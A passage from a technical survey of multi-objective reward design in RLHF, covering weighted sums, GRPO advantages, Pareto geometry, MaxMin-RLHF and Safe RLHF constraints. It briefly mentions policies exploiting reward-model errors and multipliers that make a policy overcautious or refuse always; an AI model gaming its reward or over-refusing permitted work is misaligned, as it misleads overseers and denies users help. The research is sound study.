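Σ_k w_k (r_{i,k} − b_k) = Σ_k w_k r_{i,k} − Σ_k w_k b_k = R_i − b_R,

because the mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means. The same holds for any baseline that is linear in the rewards, such as the mean of the other rollouts in the group. The policy gradient multiplies each rollout's advantage by the gradient of its log-probability, so equal advantages give equal updates, rollout by rollout.

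Here is an invented group of four answers to a mathematics problem, with a weight of 1 on being correct and 0.5 on being short.

| Rollout | Correct | Short | Total | Advantage from correctness | Advantage from brevity, × 0.5 | Sum of the two | Total minus its mean (1.125) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | +0.25 | +0.125 | +0.375 | +0.375 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | +0.25 | +0.125 | +0.375 | +0.375 |
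| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.25 | −0.375 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.75 | +0.125 | −0.625 | −0.625 |

The last two columns agree. Rollout 3 is correct, yet training makes it less likely because the penalty for its length outweighs the reward for its correctness. The separate columns show why the number is negative, but they don't change it. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that training can make a correct rollout less likely whenever a developer includes correctness in a composite reward. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, describes the same loss of information geometrically. If the other rollouts stay fixed, GRPO gives the same advantage to all reward vectors with the same weighted sum.

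GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the totals, which is the same for the whole group, so it changes how much a prompt counts but not the balance between objectives on that prompt. A nonlinear baseline, such as the median, breaks the identity for individual rollouts, but the average update stays the same if the baseline doesn't depend on the rollout it is applied to.

The identity also requires adding the advantages before clipping, which is easier to miss. Suppose a token's probability has risen to 1.3 times its old value, PPO's clipping range ends at 1.2, and the token's advantages on two objectives are +1 and −0.9. The advantages sum to +0.1, so clipping removes the gradient. If the developer instead clips each objective's loss separately and then adds the losses, clipping removes only the gradient from the +1, and the −0.9 still pushes the token's probability down.

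### What has to change for the vector to matter

Some training methods that depart from a fixed weighted sum amount to using a different scalar reward, which a developer could have written down before training. Others have effects that no reward function fixed in advance could reproduce.

| Addition | What it changes | Could a reward fixed in advance do the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Per-objective normalisation | Divides each objective's advantages by their own spread | No, because the spread depends on the other rollouts |
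| A nonlinear rule for each response | Scores a response by its lowest entry, for example | Yes, but that reward isn't a weighted sum |
| A constraint on an average | Raises an objective's weight while the policy misses a target | Only if the developer already knew the final weight |
| Gradient surgery | Alters the objectives' separate gradients before adding them | Generally not |
| Weights that vary | Changes the trade-off by prompt, by user or during training | Yes for prompts; each user needs a separate reward; no for changes during training |

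Standardising each objective's rewards before adding them still gives a weighted sum on each prompt, but the sampled responses partly determine the weights. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, derived these weights by holding the normalisation statistics constant. Adding raw rewards weights objective k by the chosen w_k, while standardising within each prompt's group of responses weights it by w_k/σ_k(x), where σ_k(x) is the spread of objective k on prompt x. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls decoupled normalisation a form of implicit reward weighting.

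### How published recipes add their rewards

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) reports that work with several rewards generally sums them and applies GRPO to the total. Its tool-calling experiments follow an earlier recipe with two rewards, a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward that runs from −3 to 3. With equal weights, going from the worst tool call to the best adds six times as much to the total as getting the format right, so the choice of reward ranges implicitly weights the rewards.

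*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) gives an unusually explicit reason for a weight. It trains search agents on the F1 score of the final answer, which measures overlap with the correct one, plus 0.25 times a score for progress in finding the right documents. Both scores run from 0 to 1, so an answer with an F1 of 1 always outranks one with an F1 of 0, whatever the agent retrieved, but retrieval can still change the ranking of two partly correct answers. Before training with this reward, the researchers tried several coefficients on 3,840 saved trajectories and measured how often the bonus reversed the ranking of two answers or flipped the sign of an advantage. This test takes little compute, and other developers could copy it. The bonus also gives the agent something to learn from when all the answers in a group have the same F1 score. That benefit comes from having a second objective and doesn't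 require keeping the two scores separate.

Some 2026 recipes standardise rewards before adding them. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn symbolic music into programs, standardises each reward within the group, takes the weighted sum and standardises the result again across the batch. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) moves further from a fixed sum. It begins with a weighted sum of accuracy and tool-use efficiency, rescaled as training finds new trade-offs, and later bases advantages on which rollouts dominate others. At that stage, the weights only order rollouts of the same rank.

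Liu and colleagues also note that DeepSeek-V3.2 uses a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The linear identity is exact under that variant, so computing a separate advantage for each objective would change nothing.

### Do weighted sums miss part of the Pareto front?

Researchers often object that weighted sums can't find solutions in concave parts of the Pareto front, where the front bends inwards. Li and colleagues give this as a reason for their method, and the locked-car example seems to confirm it. Let w be the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w the weight on harmlessness. The full explanation (A) scores 0.1 + 0.8w, the refusal (C) scores 0.9 − 0.8w, and the balanced answer (B) scores 0.45 whatever the weight. The scores of A and C add up to 1, so the better of them is always at least 0.5 and B never scores highest.

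But RLHF trains a distribution over responses, and its objective is an average. For one prompt, the policy's average reward vector is

**J**(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) **r**(x, y).

As π ranges over all distributions, **J**(π) covers every weighted average of the response vectors, so the set of its values is convex. Averaging over many prompts keeps it convex. In the example, the upper edge of the set is the straight line from A to C, and B lies below the midpoint of that line, which is the average reward from choosing between A and C by coin flip. Maximizing a weighted sum doesn't select B because B isn't on the front for average rewards.

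Tasks with many steps need a longer argument, since a choice at one step affects which situations come up later. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning: Convexity, Stationarity and Pareto Optimality* (Lu, Herman and Yu, 2023) covers tasks with finitely many states and actions, an infinite horizon and discounted rewards. It considers stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. The paper proves that the set of average returns these policies can achieve is convex, although researchers had believed for over a decade that its shape was irregular. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises some weighted sum of the returns with non-negative weights, and maximising a sum with strictly positive weights always gives a Pareto-optimal policy.

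The objection is right about deterministic policies, which always make the same choice in the same situation. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) already distinguished these from policies that can choose randomly. If the user's utility is nonlinear and only deterministic policies are allowed, a developer needs the whole Pareto set. If random choice is allowed, the developer only needs to find the policies that are optimal for some choice of weights and mix them.

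A small benchmark called Space Traders illustrates both what weighted sums can express and what they cannot. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) uses it to test algorithms that learn deterministic policies. A ship delivers goods to another planet and returns with the payment. On each leg it can take a slow, safe route, take a faster, riskier one, or teleport with a 15 per cent chance of failure. The aim is to travel as fast as possible while succeeding at least 88 per cent of the time. The best of the nine deterministic policies goes out by the faster route and returns by the safe one, succeeding 90 per cent of the time in an average of 14.5 time units. No choice of weights ranks it first. A policy that mixes two plans is faster. It uses the safe route both ways on a third of its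 trips, and on the rest it teleports out and returns by the safe route. By the figures that Ding and colleagues list, it also succeeds 90 per cent of the time, but averages only 13 units.

Language models normally sample their answers, so the convexity argument is the relevant one for training. However, a model that always outputs its most likely token is deterministic, although it can still approximate a mixture by answering different prompts differently. A real network also can't represent every distribution, so the average rewards it can reach don't necessarily form a convex set.

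### Why weights are still hard to use

Even when a weighted sum can reach every point on the front, it may be a poor way to choose a particular one. In the locked-car example, A, C and every mixture of them tie at 0.5 when w = 0.5, but when w = 0.51 the best policy gives A every time. Nearly all weights lead to a corner of the set, and the few that allow a mixture don't determine which mixture. Lu, Herman and Yu identify this as a main reason why weighted sums disappoint in practice. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) finds the same geometry in its setting, where every Pareto-optimal point is a mixture of corners and a policy on an edge between two corners needs to randomise in at most one state.

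Lu, Herman and Yu address this by adding a strongly concave term, such as the entropy of the policy's choices, to every objective. This rounds off the corners, so a small change in the weights produces a small change in the best policy. In tests on four simulated robots, their method beat earlier weighted-sum methods, and its results varied less between training runs. Too large an entropy term hurt the final result.

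RLHF already has a term of this kind. When the weights sum to one, subtracting the KL penalty from the total is the same as subtracting it from every objective. Suppose the reference model gives the four locked-car responses equal probability and β = 0.1. The formula for the optimal policy then gives:

| Weight on helpfulness | A (full method) | B (balanced) | C (refusal) | D (muddled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
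| 0.50 | 36% | 22% | 36% | 5% |
| 0.55 | 51% | 21% | 23% | 5% |

The penalty makes the policy shift gradually instead of jumping to A. B now appears about a fifth of the time, but only because the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model. With this reference model, no choice of weights makes B the most common answer.

Results can still change far out of proportion to changes in the weights. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley report in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that, on some problems in their work on avoiding side effects, single-objective agents took much more time and effort to tune for a safe policy than multi-objective agents did.

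### Averages or single responses

The coin flip between A and C beats B only because the comparison uses averages. Whether that is right depends on where the developer applies the scalarisation rule f:

- average-first: f(E[**r**]), which averages each objective and then applies the rule;
- response-first: E[f(**r**)], which applies the rule to each response and then averages the results.

The scalarised expected return applies the scoring rule to the average reward vector, while the expected scalarised return applies it to each response's vector and then averages the scores. The two are equal for a weighted sum, but under other rules they can rank policies in opposite orders. For example, the minimum rule scores a vector by its lowest entry. Under the scalarised expected return, the coin flip between A and C scores 0.5 and always giving B scores 0.45. Under the expected scalarised return,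 the coin flip scores only 0.1, because A and C both have a lowest entry of 0.1, while B still scores 0.45.

Ding and colleagues illustrate the choice with two everyday cases. A commuter who wants to spend less time travelling can accept an occasional terrible day if the average is good. A patient choosing a treatment cares about the cure and side effects in their own case, not the average across patients. Harmful answers resemble the patient's case, because refusing one user doesn't undo the harm of giving instructions to another. Computing cost is closer to the commuter's case, because a developer pays the total bill.

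The choice also determines whether training needs the vector. A response-first rule produces one number per response, f(**r**(x, y)), and ordinary RLHF can maximise it. So a developer who wants B can get it from a scalar reward, just not from a weighted sum. An average-first rule is different, because the value of one response depends on what else the policy does. Its gradient is

∇f(**J**) = Σ_k (∂f/∂J_k) ∇J_k,

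which is a weighted sum whose weights change as the averages move. An agent that sees only a reward combined beforehand can't optimise an average-first goal directly, as Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley point out. When f is concave and increasing, some fixed weights do make the best policy optimal, but the developer would have to know them in advance, and other policies may tie with it.

Timing is a further problem for agents that take many steps. Vamplew and colleagues' 2024 paper on pluralistic alignment stresses that a nonlinear rule must apply to the rewards accumulated over the whole task, not to each step. An agent might meet a safety threshold halfway through and fall below it later, so the combined reward can be computed only at the end. Ordinary chat training already works this way, since the reward model scores the finished response. But a single score at the end gives an agent much less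 to learn from when it has made hundreds of tool calls.

### Is a scalar reward enough?

These technical points are part of an older dispute about whether one number can represent everything an agent should care about. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities could arise from maximising a reward. For example, a squirrel needs perception, memory and planning to minimise its hunger. They define reward as a scalar and say that it can represent weighted combinations of objectives, as well as attitudes to risk.

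In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that animals have several drives, which work on different time scales. Pain demands an immediate response, for example, while hunger can wait. They grant that the brain may convert these drives into something like a common currency, but argue that the exchange rate changes with context, so that food is worth more to a hungry animal. Their argument about concave regions doesn't hold for unrestricted averages. Their better example is lexicographic preference, where one objective has absolute priority and another only breaks ties. No scalar can represent this in general, but a weighted sum can do so for single responses with coarse scores. If safety and helpfulness are whole numbers from 0 to 4, then 5 × safety + helpfulness ranks every pair of responses correctly. Averages needn't be whole numbers, so a policy could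 still trade a small loss of average safety for a larger gain in helpfulness.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked what a person's preferences must be like for a scalar reward to represent them. They consider preferences between probability distributions over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and prove that a reward paid step by step is possible exactly when five axioms hold:

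1. Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
3. Independence: mixing both options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't reverse the preference.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

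The first four are the classical axioms of expected utility. Standard RLHF needs only these four because it scores each response as a whole. They guarantee that a scalar reward exists, but not that it is a weighted sum of the developer's chosen objectives. Much of the dispute confuses these two claims. Failing to find a good weighted sum doesn't show that no scalar reward would work.

Constraints on averages are a real exception, and Bowling and colleagues show that they can violate independence and continuity. In the locked-car example, suppose a developer requires average harmlessness of at least 0.5 and, subject to that, wants the most helpful policy. Always refusing (C) meets the requirement and always explaining (A) doesn't, so the developer prefers C. Mixing C half and half with itself still gives C, with helpfulness of 0.1. Mixing A half and half with C gives the coin flip, which just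 meets the requirement and has helpfulness of 0.5. The developer therefore prefers C to A but prefers the mixture of A and C to C alone, which violates independence.

Bowling and colleagues conclude that such a constraint falls outside their account of goals. A developer might reasonably conclude instead that a budget shouldn't have to satisfy independence, since how much of it one answer may use depends on how much the others use. Both positions are consistent with the theorem.

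Other goals can't be expressed as a weighted sum for reasons that have little to do with the number of objectives. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks can't be captured by any reward that depends only on the current state and action. In one such task, an agent must act differently in two states but may choose which action goes with which state, so the right action in one state depends on what the agent does in the other. Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to the fifth axiom.

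Completeness may be the hardest axiom to accept for human values. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals whose parts are comparable and have a common measure. A person might have no settled view on whether A or C is the better reply about the locked car, which isn't the same as thinking them equally good. But a deployed policy still gives each reply with some probability, so a vector can preserve the uncertainty only until someone chooses a policy.

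### Inspection and adjustment

A vector can also be useful when training uses only its sum. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley argue that separate values allow more informative explanations. A robot could report that turning left took a few seconds longer and halved the risk of hitting someone, whereas an agent with one combined value could report only that left scored higher. Vamplew and colleagues use separate values in a cycle of review and adjustment, in which the agent learns policies for many possible trade-offs, an overseer selects one and examines the results, and the overseer can then change the trade-off without retraining the agent.

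Inspecting a reward only requires a developer to record its separate scores. Anthropic used a single score, but its separate plots for harmlessness and helpfulness prompts served the same purpose. The recorded scores show how a reward model judged each response, but they don't explain why the policy wrote it. Separate scores also make adjustment easier, because a developer can change a weight and retrain without collecting new judgements. Changing the trade-off without retraining requires several policies or one model trained for many different weightings.

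Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley acknowledge that multi-objective methods generally need more computation, and that the extra computation grows with the number of objectives. A commenter on their post asked what the approach offers beyond the obvious consequences of splitting a reward into channels. This is a fair challenge for a fixed weighted sum because, by the linear identity, the policy learns exactly what it would have learned from the total, so the channels help only the people who read them.

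## Worst-case rules and constraints

Under a fixed weighted sum, a large enough gain on one objective offsets any loss on another. Developers often don't want to allow this tradeoff when safety is involved. For example, making instructions for breaking into a car clearer doesn't make it more acceptable to give them to a thief. Developers can limit the tradeoff with a different scoring rule or a constraint. The effect of either depends heavily on whether the limit applies to each response or to an average over many.

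### The minimum and the Chebyshev rule

The minimum rule scores a response by its lowest entry:

f(**r**) = min_k r_k.

As the locked-car example showed, this rule ranks the balanced answer (B) first when it is applied to each response, but ranks a coin flip between the full explanation (A) and the refusal (C) above B when it is applied to average scores. If it is applied to each response, with the same KL penalty and reference model as before, the optimal policy gives B 78 per cent of the time, the muddled answer (D) 17 per cent, and A and C about 2 per cent each. D is more likely than A or C, even though B dominates it, because A and C each have one very low score. Under this rule, improving a response on anything except its weakest objective does not raise its score.

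The Chebyshev rule adds a target z_k and a weight w_k for each objective, and picks the response whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest:

minimise max_k w_k (z_k − r_k).

With equal weights and a target of 1 on every objective, it ranks responses exactly as the minimum does. The weights set how large a shortfall on one objective must be to count as much as a given shortfall on another. With targets of 1 and weights that sum to 1, B ranks first when the weight on helpfulness is between about 0.38 and 0.62. A ranks first above that range and C below it, so each of the three Pareto-optimal responses is best for some choice of weights.

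A smooth version replaces the maximum with a logarithm of exponentials. Writing s_k for the weighted shortfall w_k(z_k − r_k), the rule becomes

minimise μ log Σ_k exp(s_k / μ).

As μ approaches zero, this approaches the largest shortfall, and with a large μ it behaves more like a sum. If shortfalls of 0.5 and 0.3 are both reduced by the same small amount, the reduction in the larger one accounts for 88 per cent of the total effect when μ = 0.1 and 55 per cent when μ = 1. Improving a response on its second-worst objective can therefore still increase its reward.

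All of these rules need objectives on comparable scales, which Bradley–Terry scores don't provide because they have no fixed zero.

### Diminishing returns

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, solve the problem of the missing zero by measuring every score against a reference response. For each objective, they subtract the reference's score, apply the sigmoid function σ and take the logarithm. They then add the results:

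u(x, y) = Σ_k log σ(r_k(x, y) − r_k^ref(x)).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(r_k − r_k^ref) is the probability that people prefer the response to the reference on objective k. If the judgements on different objectives are independent given the prompt and response, then u is the log-probability that people prefer the response to the reference on every objective. The independence assumption is necessary because separate reward models contain no information about how the judgements affect each other. For example, an annotator who thinks a response is harmful may also be less willing to call it helpful.

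The transform is nearly linear for scores well below the reference and flattens above it. Suppose people prefer one response to the reference 99 per cent of the time and another 99.9 per cent of the time. With a KL coefficient of 1, training on raw scores multiplies the ratio of the second response's probability to the first's by about ten, compared with the reference model. Training on transformed scores raises that ratio by only about 1 per cent.

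The same flattening limits trade-offs between objectives. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compare a response that beats the reference 90 per cent of the time on each of two objectives with one that does so 45 per cent of the time on one and 99 per cent on the other. The two responses have the same total raw score, but the transformed sum favours the balanced one by a factor of 1.8 (0.9 × 0.9 divided by 0.45 × 0.99). A gain on one objective can still offset a loss on another, but only up to a point. If a response starts level with the reference on both helpfulness and harmlessness, even an unlimited gain in helpfulness can't offset a drop in harmlessness of more than 1.1 log-odds.

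The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with a small PaLM 2 model as the policy. The helpfulness and harmlessness reward models each had 220 million parameters. The baseline was a weighted sum of raw scores, for which they tried nine weights and reported the best. A response counted as a win if a larger evaluator, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both objectives. The transformed sum won more often than the baseline at every distance from the starting model that they compared.

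The gain appeared even when the researchers generated several responses and kept the one with the highest combined score. They attribute the gain close to the starting model mainly to the limit on trade-offs, and the much larger gain further away to reduced exploitation of errors in the reward models. In a test on helpfulness, subtracting the reference score alone left performance unchanged, as the theory predicts, and applying the log-sigmoid alone, with a fixed reference of zero, made it worse. The choice of reference therefore matters, and it partly takes over the role of the weights. For training on both objectives, the researchers set the helpfulness reference at the 75th percentile of the starting model's scores because the best weighted sum had favoured helpfulness. The experiment is good evidence for the shape of the reward, but the models are small by current standards and the evaluator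 learned from the same preference data.

### MaxMin-RLHF: the minimum over groups

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the minimum to averages. Each entry in their reward vector represents a group of people, and they maximise the average reward of the worst-off group:

max_π min_u E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The method first finds the groups by assigning each user to the reward model that best predicts that user's choices, refitting each model to its assigned users, and repeating both steps. It then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and makes a PPO update for that group.

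This amounts to a weighted sum whose weights change during training. *MPO* (2025) shows that the max-min problem is the same as choosing weights that minimise the best achievable weighted sum. In the locked-car example with the KL penalty, those weights are 0.5 and 0.5, so the optimal policy is the same as the earlier one with equal weights, with A and C at 36 per cent each and B at 22 per cent. The average-based minimum protects the worse-off objective, but it doesn't make balanced answers the most common.

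Chakraborty and colleagues showed that a single reward model can predict a minority's choices poorly. With two equal groups of simulated users, the model correctly predicted 67 per cent of the first group's choices and 70 per cent of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, accuracy was 72 per cent for the majority and 42 per cent for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

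The researchers then trained Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and measured how often GPT-4 preferred its answers to the original model's. On one pair of groups, MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5 per cent of the time by the first group's standards and 60.0 per cent by the second's. The single-reward policy trained on the ten-to-one data scored 55.1 and 45.1 per cent. The single-reward policy trained on equal groups is a fairer baseline, because MaxMin-RLHF's separate reward models were also learned from evenly divided users. It scored 56.0 and 52.0 per cent, and on the other two pairs of groups MaxMin-RLHF led it by only about 1 to 3 points. The test used 50 prompts, so leads that small are weak evidence.

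The lack of a fixed zero point for rewards is a problem here too, because the method compares the groups' average rewards directly. Without a common reference point, the group with the lowest average may not be the one the policy serves worst.

### Steering an average into a target set

A developer may have a range of acceptable outcomes in mind, such as average helpfulness of at least 0.4 and average harmlessness of at least 0.55. Blackwell's approachability theorem (1956) covers this kind of goal in repeated games with vector payoffs. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (Paxton, 2026) states the condition for a closed convex target set. A player can steer the average payoff into the set, whatever the opponent does, exactly when, for each half-space containing the set, the player can guarantee an expected payoff inside that half-space.

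The procedure is simple. Find the point in the target set nearest to the current average, use the direction towards it as the weights for the next round, and play the best response to those weights. *An Online Multiobjective Policy Gradient for Long-run Average-reward Markov Decision Process* (2025) uses this rule to adapt the weights in reinforcement learning. Here it is for the locked-car responses and the target above, starting from A:

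| Round | Response given | Average so far (helpful, harmless) | Remaining shortfall | Objective to favour next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.45 in harmlessness | Harmlessness |
| 2 | C | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.05 in harmlessness | Harmlessness |
| 3 | C | 0.37, 0.63 | 0.03 in helpfulness | Helpfulness |
| 4 | A | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.05 in harmlessness | Harmlessness |
| 5 | C | 0.42, 0.58 | None | – |

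The average reaches the target after five rounds, although neither A nor C meets it alone. In general, the distance to the set is at most a constant divided by the square root of the number of rounds, so making the bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds.

*Projection Optimization* (2025) brings this approach to RLHF with several objectives. Its analysis also covers targets that no policy can reach, where it uses the closest that any policy can come as the standard. But such proofs don't fully match how neural networks are trained. The theorem requires a good enough response to the weights in every round, whereas a training run takes a few noisy gradient steps before the weights change again. The theorem also describes the average over all rounds, but a developer normally deploys only the last policy. In the table, that policy would always refuse. The developer could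 save the policies from every round and choose one at random for each prompt, but that means storing and serving several large models.

### Safe RLHF: a constraint with a learned price

Constrained optimisation maximises one objective while keeping another within a set limit. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) was the first to combine this standard method from safe reinforcement learning with RLHF. Its method has four steps.

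Annotators first marked each response as safe or unsafe, where safe meant no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of responses for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. They agreed with one another on 69.0 per cent of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5 per cent of safety comparisons, compared with 61.7 per cent when asked for one overall preference.

**Reward and cost models.** The reward model R learns from the helpfulness rankings with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The cost model C gives higher scores to more harmful responses, and its loss has two extra terms for the safety labels:

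−log σ(C(x, y_w) − C(x, y_l)) − log σ(s_w · C(x, y_w)) − log σ(s_l · C(x, y_l)).

Here y_w is the more harmful response, and s is +1 for a response that annotators marked as unsafe and −1 for a safe one. The extra terms push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. Zero then marks the boundary between safe and unsafe, which a constraint requires and which can't be determined from comparisons alone.

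**The constraint.** Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they settled for a limit on the average:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0,

where d is a safety margin that the developer chooses.

**The multiplier.** Writing J_R for the expected reward and J_C for the left-hand side of the constraint, the Lagrangian method turns the problem into

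min_θ max_{λ ≥ 0} [−J_R(θ) + λ · J_C(θ)],

where θ stands for the policy's parameters. The Lagrange multiplier λ is the price of harm in units of reward. Training alternates between improving the policy on R − λC, with a KL penalty, and adjusting the price:

ln λ_{k+1} = ln λ_k + α · λ_k · J_C(θ_k).

The multiplier λ rises while the policy violates the constraint and falls while the cost is below its limit. If λ = 1, α = 0.04 and the moving average of the cost is 2 above its limit, ln λ rises by 0.08 and λ becomes about 1.08. If λ had already fallen to 0.1, the same violation would raise it by less than 1 per cent, so the multiplier reacts slowly after a long period without violations.

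The researchers ran this process three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-tuned model. Each round used newly labelled data, and from the second round they added prompts that had provoked harmful answers. On the evaluation prompts, the share of responses that annotators marked as harmful fell from 53.08 per cent to 2.45 per cent. Human ratings rose by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. New prompts, new labels and repeated training all contributed to these large improvements, so the results don't isolate the effect of the constraint.

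Dai and colleagues trained policies on R − νC with ν fixed at seven values between 0.01 and 100, then had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with the original model's. In these comparisons, very high and very low values of ν improved one objective at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF.

In theory, an adjustable weight shouldn't reach any policy that a fixed weight can't. With a KL penalty, the best policy that meets the constraint is also the best policy for a weighted sum with ν fixed at the final multiplier. The advantage in the experiment could come from finding a better weight than the seven fixed ones that Safe RLHF tested, or from changing the weight during training. A run with the weight fixed at Safe RLHF's final value would have helped to separate the two explanations.

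### Why the multiplier oscillates

The multiplier λ responds to violations after they happen. It keeps rising while the policy is too harmful, and may be far too high by the time the policy meets the constraint. The policy then becomes overcautious until λ falls, and λ may fall so far that harmful answers return.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates the mechanism with a simple game in which one player chooses x to maximise xy and the other chooses y to minimise it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players take gradient steps of size α at the same time, each step multiplies their distance from the solution by √(1 + α²), so they spiral outwards. With α = 0.5, they are about three times as far away after ten steps. Standard guarantees for such games apply to the players' average position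 over all steps, so they don't cover a developer who deploys the last policy.

Optimistic updates counter the spiral by anticipating the other player's next move. In the version that Li, Ju and Shroff used for training, the multiplier follows

2g_t − g_{t−1},

where g_t is the current gradient for the multiplier and g_{t−1} is the previous one. If the violation is shrinking, this correction slows the rise in λ before the policy overshoots.

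They prove that the last policy and multiplier converge to the optimum, with the bound on the error shrinking by a constant factor at each step. The proof makes several assumptions:

- some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare;
- rewards are bounded;
- the reference model gives every allowed response at least some minimum probability;
- each update finds the exact optimum over all probability distributions.

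The last assumption fails for a neural network. A second result replaces it with conditions on how smoothly the policy depends on its parameters and on the size of the errors in each update. This result guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum. The size of that neighbourhood depends on the update errors and the minimum probability. An answer of several hundred tokens can have a tiny probability, so the guarantee may be very loose for real language models.

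The toy example has two responses and a constraint that the riskier one appears at most 30 per cent of the time. With step sizes of 0.6 for both the policy and the multiplier, the ordinary method diverges while the optimistic one converges. Reducing the multiplier's step size may be a simpler remedy. According to a linear approximation near the optimum, the ordinary method is also stable there if the policy and multiplier update simultaneously and the multiplier's step size is below about 0.24.

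Li, Ju and Shroff also trained Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from the first round of Safe RLHF. The optimistic method scored higher on helpfulness and safety than the ordinary one, according to the same kind of models that guided training. However, Li and colleagues deliberately chose step sizes that would make the ordinary method unstable. The policy's learning rate was about five times that of Dai and colleagues, and the multiplier's was at least twelve times theirs. The experiment shows that optimism makes training more stable at large step sizes, but not how much it would improve a carefully tuned run. The practical version applied optimism only to the multiplier and used PPO for the policy, so it differs somewhat from the algorithm in the proof.

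### What an average leaves unprotected

A policy can meet a constraint on average cost and still give dangerous answers. If harmful responses have a cost of +6 and safe ones −6, an average limit of zero allows half of all responses to be harmful. Safe RLHF used a limit of −3 in its second and third rounds, which in this example would still allow a quarter. Adding requests for recipes, which nearly always get very safe answers, also lowers the average cost and leaves more room for harmful answers elsewhere.

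Several later methods strengthen the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint, and aims to provide one. However, high confidence that the average cost is below its limit does not guarantee that any single response is safe. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another method, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its mean. This can rule out some policies whose average cost is acceptable only because many safe answers offset a few very harmful ones.

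*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) defines safety for each prompt and response, so that a pair is safe only if C(x, y) ≤ 0. One way to build this into a constraint is to average only the violations:

E[max(0, C(x, y))] ≤ 0.

Very safe responses now contribute zero, so they can't offset harmful ones, and a policy meets the constraint only if harmful responses have zero probability. A language model that gives every token some probability can't fully achieve that, so the developer has to accept a small positive limit or use a penalty. Both options work only if the cost model scores harmful responses as harmful.

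Other scores can also outweigh safety within a group of rollouts. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a simulated patient to train an agent to talk to people with dementia. One of their baselines standardises five scores separately, including safety, and adds them. They warn that a dialogue with a safety violation can still get a positive advantage if its other scores are high enough. For example, if one dialogue in a group of ten violates safety, its standardised safety score is −3. If its other four scores are each one standard deviation above average, its total is +1 and training makes the violation more likely. The penalty is weaker when violations are common. If half the group violates safety, each violation gets a standardised safety score of only −1.

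Song and colleagues replace the safety score with a veto. A safe dialogue keeps the advantage from its other scores, and a dialogue with a violation gets −16 on every turn. The other scores are ranks between −1 and 1, and no safe turn can go below −5, so a dialogue with a violation always ranks below a safe one. The veto is similar to a gate, which gives one reward only if another has reached a threshold.

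Adding only the veto to the five-score baseline reduced the share of test dialogues with violations from 7.6 to 2.8 per cent, while the average rating for quality of care fell from 0.74 to 0.72. The complete method, which also uses ranks and rewards for individual turns, had violations in 2.1 per cent of dialogues and a care rating of 0.82. An AI model other than the training judge scored these tests, which reduces the risk that the agent had only learned to satisfy one judge. The veto prevents good care in one part of a dialogue from offsetting a violation in another. However, a few violations remained, and the veto can't penalise those that the safety judge misses.

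## Normalising and gating the rewards

In the dementia-care study, the baseline standardised five scores and added them, so good scores on the other objectives could outweigh a safety violation. Standardising determines how much a gain on one objective offsets a loss on another, as the ranges of the raw scores do in a plain sum.

### How scale changes the trade-off

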